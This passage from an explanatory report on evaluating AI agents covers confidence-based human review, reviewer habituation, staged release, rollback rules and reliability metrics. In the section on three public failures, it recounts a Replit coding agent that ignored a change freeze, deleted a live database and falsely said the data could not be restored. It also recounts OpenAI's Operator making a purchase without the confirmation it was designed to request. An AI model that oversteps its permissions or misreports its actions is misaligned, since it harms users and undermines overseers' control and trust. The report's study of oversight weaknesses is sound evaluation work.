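The benchmark's data suggest that 90% may be too high for the cases a confidence rule sends to people. Three AI models produced the reference verdicts, and clinicians checked a sample. In the CliniCARE-Bench paper, Chatrath and colleagues report that the clinicians agreed with the reference on 64 of 70 cases, or 91%, but on only 18 of the 24 cases where one of the three models had dissented, or 75%. A confidence rule probably sends people many of these harder cases. At 75%, the rule for Sonnet 5 would still qualify, but the rule for GPT-5.4 would not. The sample is small, and some of the disagreements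 may be due to mistakes in the reference. Two clinicians who judged the same 25 cases agreed with each other on only 80%.

Reviewers also do worse when they have already seen a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were simulated and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures don't transfer directly to a real product. But if the shop's staff corrected 45.5% of the errors they saw, the total in the worked example would be about 87 instead of 95.

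Reviewers can be confident and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made a check fail. They often missed silent ones while remaining highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that spelled out the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

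### Approval by habit

Reviewers may also become less careful as they review more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or rejected a coding agent's commands one at a time. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

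If the shop's staff caught only 13.6% of the errors they saw, reviewing 30 requests would raise the number of correct refunds from 80 to 82. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, and Anthropic was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The kind of review also seems to matter. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of individual requests from Anthropic's coding agent but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The higher rejection rate suggests that people read the plans, though it doesn't show whether they reject the right ones.

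Evidence from real work supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on the code fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

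A READY queue may suffer less from this problem because it concentrates errors. In the worked example, half of the reviewed requests are wrong, compared with a fifth of all requests. The study's figures imply that about 45% of the unseen cases Sonnet 5 sent to review were wrong. A reviewer who finds errors in half the cases is less likely to approve by reflex than one who almost never finds any. This benefit will shrink if the agent improves and errors become rare.

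The number of cases may matter too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can properly check. The READY study gives h the same value whether people review a tenth of the cases or nearly all of them. But a higher target means people must review more cases, and tired reviewers may miss enough errors to cancel part of the gain.

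The shop should test its reviewers as well as the agent. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose effectiveness a company has to evaluate directly. The shop could plant errors among the refunds, as it does with drafts in setting A, and compare how many of them staff correct at the start and end of a shift. It should then use the lower figure to choose the review rule. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. It is important to measure this in the real workplace because most studies of oversight still use artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out.

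### How high the target can go

A hospital would have good reason to reject a target of 76%. If its reviewers really are right 90% of the time, it could reach 90% by having them check everything. A 76% target would reduce their work but allow up to 24 wrong verdicts in every 100 instead of ten. Chatrath and colleagues picked their example targets from the range in which most systems could avoid full review, so the targets reflect what agents could do rather than what an audit requires. They reply that each organisation sets its own target and that the study only illustrates the method.

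The share of cases that need human review rises quickly with the target. At 80%, Sonnet 5 sends 41.6% of cases to review and GPT-5.4 sends 59.2%, while all three Gemini systems send every case. *Introducing READY*, the company's announcement by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, reports that at a target of about 85%, every system sends all its cases to review.

That last result is largely due to the five-point margin. To aim for 85%, the team had to choose a rule that scored 90% on the first half of the cases, which was also the assumed accuracy of the reviewers. The rule that Sonnet 5 used for the 80% target had a lower bound of 85.6% on the unseen cases, so it would have met an 85% target with 41.6% of cases reviewed. The team would need new cases to confirm this, but the method may be less limited than the announcement suggests.

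R still can't exceed the higher of a and h, because it is an average of the two. This makes human review a weak defence against rare, serious errors. The shop's limit in setting B is one wrong payment in 250 requests. If reviewers let a wrong payment through in one of every ten requests they see, the shop reaches that limit once they review 4% of requests, even if the agent makes no mistakes on the rest. A lower refund limit in the payment software would be a stronger defence.

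Scale AI has a commercial interest in this way of judging agents, because it benefits if customers conclude that an accuracy score is not enough and that they need help with the rest. It advertises its services with the line "Agents are easy to build and hard to trust", and in Software Engineering Daily's *SED1955 Scale AI* (2026) one of the leaders of its enterprise business called reliable applications and agents a big part of what it does. Its researchers don't directly address this interest, but they describe the testbed as open and built it on evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. They also published results that weaken their case, including the rival rule that needed less review. The arithmetic is easy to check, and the idea of dividing work by confidence is decades older than READY. Outside researchers should still repeat the study with real reviewers before anyone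 relies on its review percentages.

### When review comes too late

The study covers only review of finished work. Such review suits an audit, where a wrong verdict does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent in setting B may have paid the refund before anyone checks its decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs doesn't reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents while they run, because some actions are costly or irreversible.

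In principle, a review rule in READY can require a person to approve an action in advance, correct the agent partway through or take over. But each intervention changes what the agent does next, so the team can no longer compare rules on saved runs. It has to run or simulate the agent separately under each rule, which costs more, and Chatrath and colleagues leave large tests of this kind to future work. Agents commonly need such intervention. Among the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites this finding as evidence of how much agents depend on human attention.

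The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by separating the decision from the payment. The agent prepares each refund, and the payment software releases it if the agent's confidence is above the cut-off and otherwise holds it until a staff member approves it. Staff then review the agent's finished work before it causes harm, and the shop can still compare cut-offs on saved runs, as long as the agent tells the customer nothing about the outcome until the refund has cleared.

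A delay of a few hours is tolerable for a refund. However, holding back low-confidence cases for review does not catch errors the agent makes confidently. On the unseen cases, about 16% of the verdicts that Sonnet 5's rule accepted without review were wrong. In setting C, an impostor with a convincing story could make the agent confident in a wrong decision, which is another reason for staff to approve every change of email address.

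## Releasing to a few users first

A test set contains only the requests its authors thought of or saved. Real customers will also ask about three orders in one message, send a photo of the wrong parcel, or give up halfway through. Some teams therefore use staged release, in which they test the essentials, release the agent to a few users or with few permissions, and widen access as evidence comes in. Part of the evaluation then happens after the agent has started work.

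Some results can't be measured until people use the agent. The shop can measure before launch that a reply takes 12 seconds, but not how many customers will close the window before it arrives. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argues in *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* that testing before launch has limits, because some necessary changes become clear only when customers use the agent.

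Tests can also omit a requirement that seemed too obvious to write down. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, describes how a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The database passed its tests, but it no longer stored any data. The test data followed a pattern, so the program could calculate each expected answer instead of looking it up. The computer scientist Ion Stoica told this story at a conference. He and his colleagues distinguish two gaps that can lie behind a passing test. A requirement gap opens when people leave something they want out of the written requirements, as would happen if the shop's policy never said that a customer can't get two refunds for the same broken mug. A model gap opens when real use differs from what a team assumed in its tests, as would happen if the shop's simulated customers always waited for a reply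 but real ones sent three messages in a row.

### From sandbox to full release

The World Economic Forum's November 2025 white paper sets out a sequence for companies that supply agents. They first screen the agent for basic abilities such as planning and tool use, then run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that imitates the real one. The agent then enters controlled deployment, where it joins real workflows under close monitoring and the team checks that its behaviour matches the decisions of people or established procedures. Full deployment follows once the agent has proved reliable, and it still requires human oversight and a fallback. The Forum compares this to the way organisations treat people, who earn permissions by performing well.

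Between the sandbox and the pilot, a team can add a stage often called shadow mode. The agent receives real requests, but staff answer them, and the team only records what the agent would have done. The shop's version of the whole sequence might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent can affect | What the shop learns | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Nothing real | Whether the agent meets the must-pass thresholds | It meets all of them |
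| Shadow mode | Nothing real | What customers actually ask for, and where the agent and staff disagree | Staff have settled every serious disagreement |
| Limited pilot | 100 conversations a day, with refunds up to $50 | How customers react, and how often they have to come back | No rollback condition met, and no more repeat requests than with staff |
| Full release | All conversations, with refunds up to $50 | Rare failures and seasonal changes | – |

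Shadow mode puts no customer at risk of a wrong refund, but its results are harder to interpret than they look. The customer replies to what the staff member wrote, so if the agent would have written something different, the rest of the conversation doesn't show how the customer would have responded to the agent. It is fairest to compare single decisions, such as whether to refund an order. Staff also make mistakes, so when they and the agent disagree, someone has to work out who was right. If they disagree on 10% of 100 conversations a day, that means ten cases to settle daily.

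Customers don't see the agent's replies in shadow mode, so the shop learns nothing about user experience from it. The shop could move next to setting A, where customers see the agent's replies only after a staff member approves them.

The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook recommends that organisations start with uses where errors do little harm and can be reversed. It also recommends rehearsing alerts, handovers and rollback in the sandbox, though it acknowledges that no sandbox fully reproduces real conditions. Any later expansion of the agent's scope, tools or authority needs new evidence and a new approval.

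It helps to expand one thing at a time. If the shop doubles the number of customers and raises the refund limit to $200 in the same week, and wrong payments then triple, it won't know which change caused the increase.

An agent can be fully released and still have limited authority. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, describes agents at Duke Energy, an American utility, that coordinate simulations for electricity grid planning, while engineers review the results and make the decisions. For some tasks, human review will be permanent.

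### When to pull the agent back

Before the pilot starts, a team should write down its rollback conditions, which are the results that would make it withdraw the agent or reduce its permissions. Otherwise it will have to decide whether a result is bad enough to act on when it most wants to continue. The Forum's playbook requires an organisation to be able to pause the agent, revoke its access and reverse its changes to a workflow without delay, and to have a named person responsible for live supervision.

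Suppose half of the 100 daily conversations in the shop's pilot are refund requests. An agent that exactly meets the threshold for setting B, one wrong payment in 250 requests, will make an average of two wrong payments in ten days. If the shop withdrew the agent after the first wrong payment, it would withdraw this acceptable agent in about 86% of ten-day pilots. Waiting for the fifth would reduce that to about 5%, and the shop would still withdraw an agent that makes wrong payments at five times the threshold rate about 97% of the time.

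Some events should stop a pilot the first time they happen. A $70 refund in setting B is one, because the payment software should have made it impossible.

These rules work only if somebody finds the wrong payments. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but few will report being paid too much. Staff should therefore check every payment during the pilot, at most about 50 a day at this scale.

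Rolling back also requires that the earlier way of working is still possible. The shop can return to setting A as long as it still has enough staff to approve every reply. If it has already cut its customer-service team to pay for the agent, switching the agent off will leave customers with nobody to answer them.

Rollbacks appear to be common. In a survey by Sinch, which sells customer-messaging services, 74% of large enterprises had rolled back an agent (*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*). A team that withdraws an agent after a bad week in a small pilot is using the process as intended, so a rollback isn't necessarily a sign of failure.

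### What teams do

The best evidence on current practice comes from Pan and colleagues, who studied agents in use between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and separately surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 had an agent in production or a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so most figures are based on fewer than 86 answers.

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | Survey, 60 answers |
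| 47% take fewer than five | Survey, 60 answers |
| 74% of teams use people to evaluate the agent's work | Survey, 31 answers |
| 66% of agents can take minutes or longer to respond | Survey, 53 answers |
| 52% mainly serve the organisation's own employees | Survey, 67 answers |
| 75% of teams evaluate without a benchmark | Interviews, 20 teams |
| 25% of agents need to respond in real time | Interviews, 20 teams |

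The 74% is the share of teams that use human evaluation at all. The abstract says these teams "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods. About half also used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. With only 31 answers, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points even if the sample were random, which it was not.

The interviews give clearer evidence that teams learn from use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a prepared set of tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which some users get one version of a system and others get another. The reasons were partly practical. A standard test would not fit one team's voice agents, for example, because the team has to adapt the tools and dialogue to each client. Several teams started with a small set of questions and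 approved answers, then added real user interactions after experts had reviewed them.

Practitioners told Pan and colleagues that they release agents to their own staff first, because mistakes matter less there and experts are nearby. Many teams also restrict what an agent can do while they learn how it behaves. Six of the interviewed teams limited their agents to reading information, and three ran them in sandboxes or simulations. One agent that helps engineers with system faults writes a report and proposes a plan, but a person makes the repair.

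This shows that staged release is common among agents that reach users, not that it prevents harm. Pan and colleagues didn't compare staged releases with sudden ones, so their results can't separate the effect of staging from the agent's quality or luck. They also recruited partly through their own networks and excluded agents that never reached a pilot.

### User experience in a pilot

A pilot is often the first chance to learn whether customers find the agent useful. Satisfaction ratings help, but customers' behaviour is usually better evidence, because many customers ignore surveys and those who answer may be unusually pleased or angry.

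| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Share of customers who leave before the agent finishes | Some leave because they already have their answer |
| Repeat requests | Share who contact the shop again about the same problem within a week | Some unhappy customers give up instead |
| Handovers to staff | Share of conversations that a person takes over | A low share may mean that customers can't find a way to reach a person |
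| Over-trust | Share of the agent's wrong answers that people accept | Some customers knowingly accept mistakes in their favour |

These measures work best together. Suppose the agent finishes 80 of 100 conversations without a handover, but 16 of those 80 customers return within a week with the same problem. Counting only handovers would give a resolution rate of 80%, when the true figure is at most 64%. To compare the agent fairly with staff, the shop should assign requests at random, because the agent's figures will look too good if it gets the easy ones.

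Over-trust is the hardest to measure. An acceptance rate alone is of little use because people should accept good answers, so the shop needs to compare how often people accept right and wrong ones. If staff in setting A approve 97% of good drafts and 90% of faulty ones, their approval is very weak evidence that a draft is good. The shop can plant faulty drafts to measure this with staff, but it shouldn't deliberately mislead customers. Instead, it can run a study with paid participants before the pilot, then check during the pilot how many customers questioned the agent's real mistakes.

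Published research offers little help with these measures. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 on evaluating agents. The figures CHAI quotes, 83% for technical metrics and 30% for human-centred ones such as trust and usability, come from this review. Safety and governance metrics appeared in 53% of the papers, and only 5%, or about four, measured anything over time.

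15% of the papers included both technical and human-centred metrics. If the two kinds were unrelated, about 25% would have included both (83% of 30%). Researchers therefore seem to study either how well an agent works or how people interact with it, but rarely both. This makes it hard to learn from the literature whether a more accurate agent is also one that people use well.

Human-centred measurement is also less standardised. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found that 72% of technical metrics referred to formal benchmarks, while only 18% of human-centred metrics used validated instruments, such as previously tested questionnaires. They argue that this imbalance makes industry's claims about productivity premature. Their data support a narrower point, because they cover what papers measured and not what companies measure privately. But a team that builds its test plan from published examples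 will probably leave out user experience.

### How much delay people will tolerate

The shop can measure the agent's speed in a sandbox, but it needs real customers to learn how much delay they will accept. Pan and colleagues' finding that two-thirds of agents can take minutes or longer is a poor guide for setting B, because most of the agents in their interviews work in the background, and some process requests hourly or overnight. Even a five-minute response can be ten times faster than waiting for a busy colleague, but customers in a live chat aren't making that comparison.

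The five interviewed teams that needed real-time responses are closer to the shop's situation. Two of them build voice agents, where a delay that nobody would notice while waiting for a report interrupts the conversation. Both were still working to match the speed of human speech. In the survey, only about 15% of respondents to a question on delay called it a critical obstacle and 59% considered it a marginal problem, though fewer than 30 people answered.

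A pilot can show how much speed to give up for accuracy. Suppose a second model that checks each refund adds eight seconds, and sandbox tests show that it reduces wrong payments from four to two per 1,000 requests. If each wrong payment loses $50, the check saves $100 per 1,000 requests. The shop could use it for a random half of pilot customers and compare how many in each half abandon the conversation. If 8% leave with the check and 5% without it, then for every $100 saved, 30 more customers leave without an answer. The shop might then keep the check only for larger refunds, where it saves more.

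### When user experience can't wait

User experience and delay need testing before the pilot if they affect the agent's safety, which is why catching faulty drafts is a must-pass test in setting A. They also need testing before the pilot if people may act on a misunderstanding before anyone can correct it. For example, a patient who takes "no urgent symptoms found" to mean "nothing is wrong" may not come back to report the problem.

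Early testing also makes sense when a bad result would force a redesign. A team can change the wording of a reply in an afternoon, but a voice agent that pauses for four seconds may need a different model and different software around it. The team should measure that delay in the first working version.

These early tests can be small. Ten people trying to get a refund in a sandbox are probably enough to discover that nobody can find the button for reaching a person. Ten is too few to tell whether abandonment is 5% or 8%, so the pilot is used to measure that.

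### How often tested agents fail customers

An agent that passes internal tests may still fail in use. In June 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 organisations with at least 100 employees for *The agent evaluation gap* (2026). Half had released an agent or other language-model feature in the past year that passed internal tests and then failed a customer, and a quarter had done so more than once. The 50% appears to be a share of all respondents, including the 8% that run no tests before release. Excluding them would raise it to about 54%.

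Later surveys gave different figures. The share was just under half in July, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports 61% for August, counting only those of the 140 respondents whose organisations test before release. For October, *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that 42% of those who test had seen failures slip through, and that about half of these failures reached customers. Kota also reports that the surveys have repeatedly found between 42% and 52%, which doesn't match August's 61%.

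These numbers aren't reliable evidence of a trend. Respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent companies in general, and the July and August surveys used separate groups of people. The October figure also seems to include failures that never reached a customer.

Even a precise figure would be weak evidence of the quality of the tests. An organisation with 30 agents has more chances to report a failure than one with a single agent. A good test can also let through a tolerable number of errors. An agent that just meets the shop's threshold for wrong payments could still make 400 of them a year, so the shop would have to answer "yes" to VentureBeat's question.

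In the June survey, only 23% of organisations automatically checked in real time whether their agents' answers were right, VentureBeat reports. Another 51% monitored only speed, cost and technical errors. That monitoring would miss an agent that quickly and cheaply pays the wrong refund. A team that can't see such errors learns little from a pilot, however slowly it widens access.

### Three public failures

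In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran commands anyway and deleted the live database. According to *The Governance Gap*, this erased records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he later restored it himself. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

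The neglected dimension was responsibility, particularly permissions. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent's credentials still allowed it to delete live data. A permission check could have found this. *The Governance Gap* calls the agent's false statement about recovery deceptive self-preservation, but the episode doesn't establish a motive, and the agent may have been wrong.

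OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a smaller mistake in February 2025. When the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him, even though OpenAI had designed it to request confirmation before a purchase. This was also a failure of responsibility, much like the MLCommons ladder's example of an agent that charges a stored card without permission. OpenAI may well have tested for it, but if an agent skipped confirmation in one purchase out of 100, a test of 20 purchases would have an 82% chance of missing the problem.

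New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business owners illegal advice. It told employers that they could fire workers for reporting harassment, as Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recount. MyCity only answered questions, so it was not an agent, but an agent could make the same error. It was weak in capability, because its task was to give correct information about the rules, and in responsibility, because people who followed its advice could break the law. The city had released it as a beta version and left it online after journalists published the errors in March 2024.

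All of these failures could have been found before release. Replit could have inspected the agent's permissions, OpenAI could have run more test purchases, and New York could have asked employment lawyers to write a hundred questions. The incidents are a reason to release to a few users first, but they are a stronger reason to be strict about what is essential to test before anyone uses the agent.

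### Who bears the risk

A pilot makes customers part of a test, often without asking them. The shop gets evidence about the agent, but a customer who is wrongly refused a refund loses money. Asking users for consent would not fully solve this, because an agent can also harm people who never use it. If an employer had followed the MyCity chatbot's advice, for example, it would have harmed a worker who had never used the chatbot.

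Legal liability gives organisations some reason to be careful. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues note that a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its assistant gave a customer incorrect information about fares. But few customers will bring a claim over $50, so the shop can't treat a lack of claims as evidence that nobody has lost money.

The shop can design the pilot so that errors mostly cost the shop rather than its customers. It could let the agent approve refunds alone but send every proposed refusal to staff. A wrong approval would cost the shop up to $50, while staff could catch a wrong refusal before it reached the customer. If the agent proposed refusing a fifth of the 50 daily refund requests, staff would have ten to review each day.

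### What a pilot can miss

At 100 conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations appears about once every ten days on average, but there is a 37% chance that a ten-day pilot won't show it at all. A failure at the limit for serious wrongful actions in setting C, one in 10,000 conversations, would appear about once every 100 days. After full release, at 200,000 conversations a year, the one-in-1,000 failure would happen roughly every other day. The shop should therefore keep its monitoring and rollback conditions in place long after the pilot.

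More conversations won't reveal a problem whose effects take months to appear. Pan and colleagues describe AI agents used in insurance whose teams learn about errors only through later financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. The shop might learn about a fraudulent refund weeks later. A pilot in March is also a poor guide to December, when customers return gifts that someone else bought.

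A trial among the shop's own staff also has almost no attackers, and a small public trial may not attract any. Pan and colleagues found that practitioners currently put correctness ahead of security, and often rely on restricted designs, such as read-only access, to keep their agents secure. Serving employees also limits an agent's exposure to attack. A team can lose both protections when it opens an agent to the public and lets it act, so it needs to finish its attack tests first.

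Supporters of staged release can reply that a team doesn't have to find every rare failure if it limits the damage in the meantime. For refunds, the calculation is simple:

maximum loss = daily limit on total refunds × days until someone notices

With a daily limit of $500 and an evening check of payments, the shop can lose at most $500 before it notices. If it checks only once a week, it can lose $3,500. These maximums apply however rare the failure is, and even if nobody thought to test for it, provided that the software enforces the limit and the check finds the error. The Forum's playbook recommends similar limits on an agent's running costs, since an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill by calling a model repeatedly.

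Caps work less well for harm that can't be measured in dollars or reversed. Leaking even one customer's address may be serious, and a stranger needs to succeed only once to take over an account. The shop therefore has to withhold permission for actions that risk such harm until other tests justify granting it. Setting C shouldn't begin with a pilot of account changes, even one limited to 100 customers.

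A low cap also limits what the shop can learn. Few thieves will spend an hour trying to deceive an agent for $50, so a clean record at that limit is weak evidence about what would happen at $1,000. Before each increase, the shop should repeat its attack tests with the higher limit and recalculate how many wrong payments it can tolerate.

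## Whether more capable agents are more reliable

Suppose the shop switches its agent to a newer model that gets more refund requests right. If the newer model also behaves more consistently, handles odd wording better and expresses confidence that better matches its accuracy, the shop can concentrate on testing capability. Otherwise, it needs to test reliability separately at every upgrade.

In the main study of this question, from Princeton University, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right, rose steeply over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little.

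### What the study measured

The agents worked on two benchmarks. One was the airline part of τ-bench, where Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. The other was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. They tested each agent under four conditions:

- **Repeated runs:** the agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its text.
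- **Reworded requests:** GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each request in five ways that imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments.
- **Faults:** tool calls sometimes timed out or returned an error.
- **Altered formats:** the tools returned the same information in a different form, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the record of the run for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check or a refund of the wrong amount.

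These tests produce twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The metrics fall into four groups, which come from a review of how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability.

| Group | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome; kinds of action; order of actions; use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success with reworded requests, with faults and with altered formats |
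| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. Safety has a separate score.

### Consistency

To score outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p of a task's runs that succeed and calculate

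outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

They then average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

A task that the agent completes in 90% of runs scores 0.8², or 0.64. So does a task it completes in 10% of runs, while one it completes in half of them scores 0. Steady failure therefore counts as consistent. This is deliberate, because the metric is meant to separate consistency from capability, and steady failures are easier to manage.

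A broken test can also raise an agent's outcome consistency score. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, reports that agents once failed every GAIA task with an Excel file because the test software lacked a component. A task that an agent fails every time scores a perfect 1 for outcome consistency.

An early draft of the paper used a faulty formula that gave a consistency score of 0 to any task with mixed results. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five scored 0, whereas the corrected formula gives 0.36. The draft's consistency figures are therefore not comparable with the final ones. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* announced this draft, which covered 14 models.

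Two other metrics compare the agent's actions across runs. The first compares the proportions of each kind of action, and the second compares their sequence. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays the refund in one run, but checks the policy before looking up the order in the next. The proportions are the same, so it scores 1 on the first metric. The second metric counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Here, two edits are needed and each sequence has three actions, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

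The metric for resources uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. Rabanser and colleagues average this coefficient over measures such as cost and time, then raise e to the negative of the result. If each measure's standard deviation is 25% of its average, the score is e^(−0.25), or about 0.78.

### Robustness

Each robustness metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of the original requests and 72% of the reworded ones scores 0.9. A weak agent can also score well, because it has little accuracy to lose. On the airline tasks, Anthropic's small 2024 model Claude 3 Haiku got 20.5% right but scored 0.98 for robustness, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

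Most models scored close to 1 for handling faults and altered formats. Their scores for handling reworded requests varied more, especially on GAIA, where a small misreading can start the agent on a completely different search. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures better than reworded requests.

The fault test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the test software injects a fault into a fifth of tool calls, but then retries each faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees an error on only about 2% of its calls. A run with ten calls has a 19% chance of containing at least one error.

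The same code also never simulates a call that goes through but returns an error, which is the fault that should worry the shop most. A real payment system can pay a refund and then time out before confirming it, and an agent that tries again may pay twice. A high score for fault robustness therefore doesn't replace the shop's own test for double refunds.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it should be right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues group the runs by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size.

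Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The score is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Assigning confidence at random would give an expected score of 0.5.

An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 refund requests right and reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but staff can't use its confidence to choose which refunds to check. The review rules in READY depend on discrimination, so good calibration alone won't make them cheaper.

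The Brier score combines the two. It squares the difference between the confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

The agent that always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79, while one that reports 95% for each of its 70 successes and 30% for each of its 30 failures scores 0.97.

Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability. It is not entirely independent of accuracy, although they describe their metrics that way. An agent that always states its average success rate, a, as its confidence scores 1 − a(1 − a). This is 0.75 for an agent that is right half the time and 0.84 for one that is right 80% of the time, although neither agent's confidence indicates which tasks it will fail. However, an agent that fails every task and always reports zero confidence scores a perfect 1.

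### What improved in two years

Claude 3 Haiku is the oldest model in the study and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash is the newest. Both are small models built for speed and low cost. Princeton gives these averages over the two benchmarks:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
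| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| **Overall reliability** | **0.69** | **0.85** |

Whether the rise in overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.85 is small depends on the comparison. It halved the distance to a perfect score, but the share of failed tasks fell by about three-quarters, from 83% to 20%. Almost four-fifths of the reliability gain came from predictability, the group whose score tends to rise with accuracy, and only about a tenth came from consistency.

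Results for individual benchmarks show the changes in more detail. The GAIA figures below come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page. The τ-bench figures come from the dashboard's pages for each model, including Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
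| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

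Outcome consistency has barely changed. GPT-5.5 got almost twice as many GAIA questions right as GPT-5.2, but its consistency score was only slightly higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.58. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same consistency score, although Haiku's consistent results are mostly failures and Gemini's are mostly successes.

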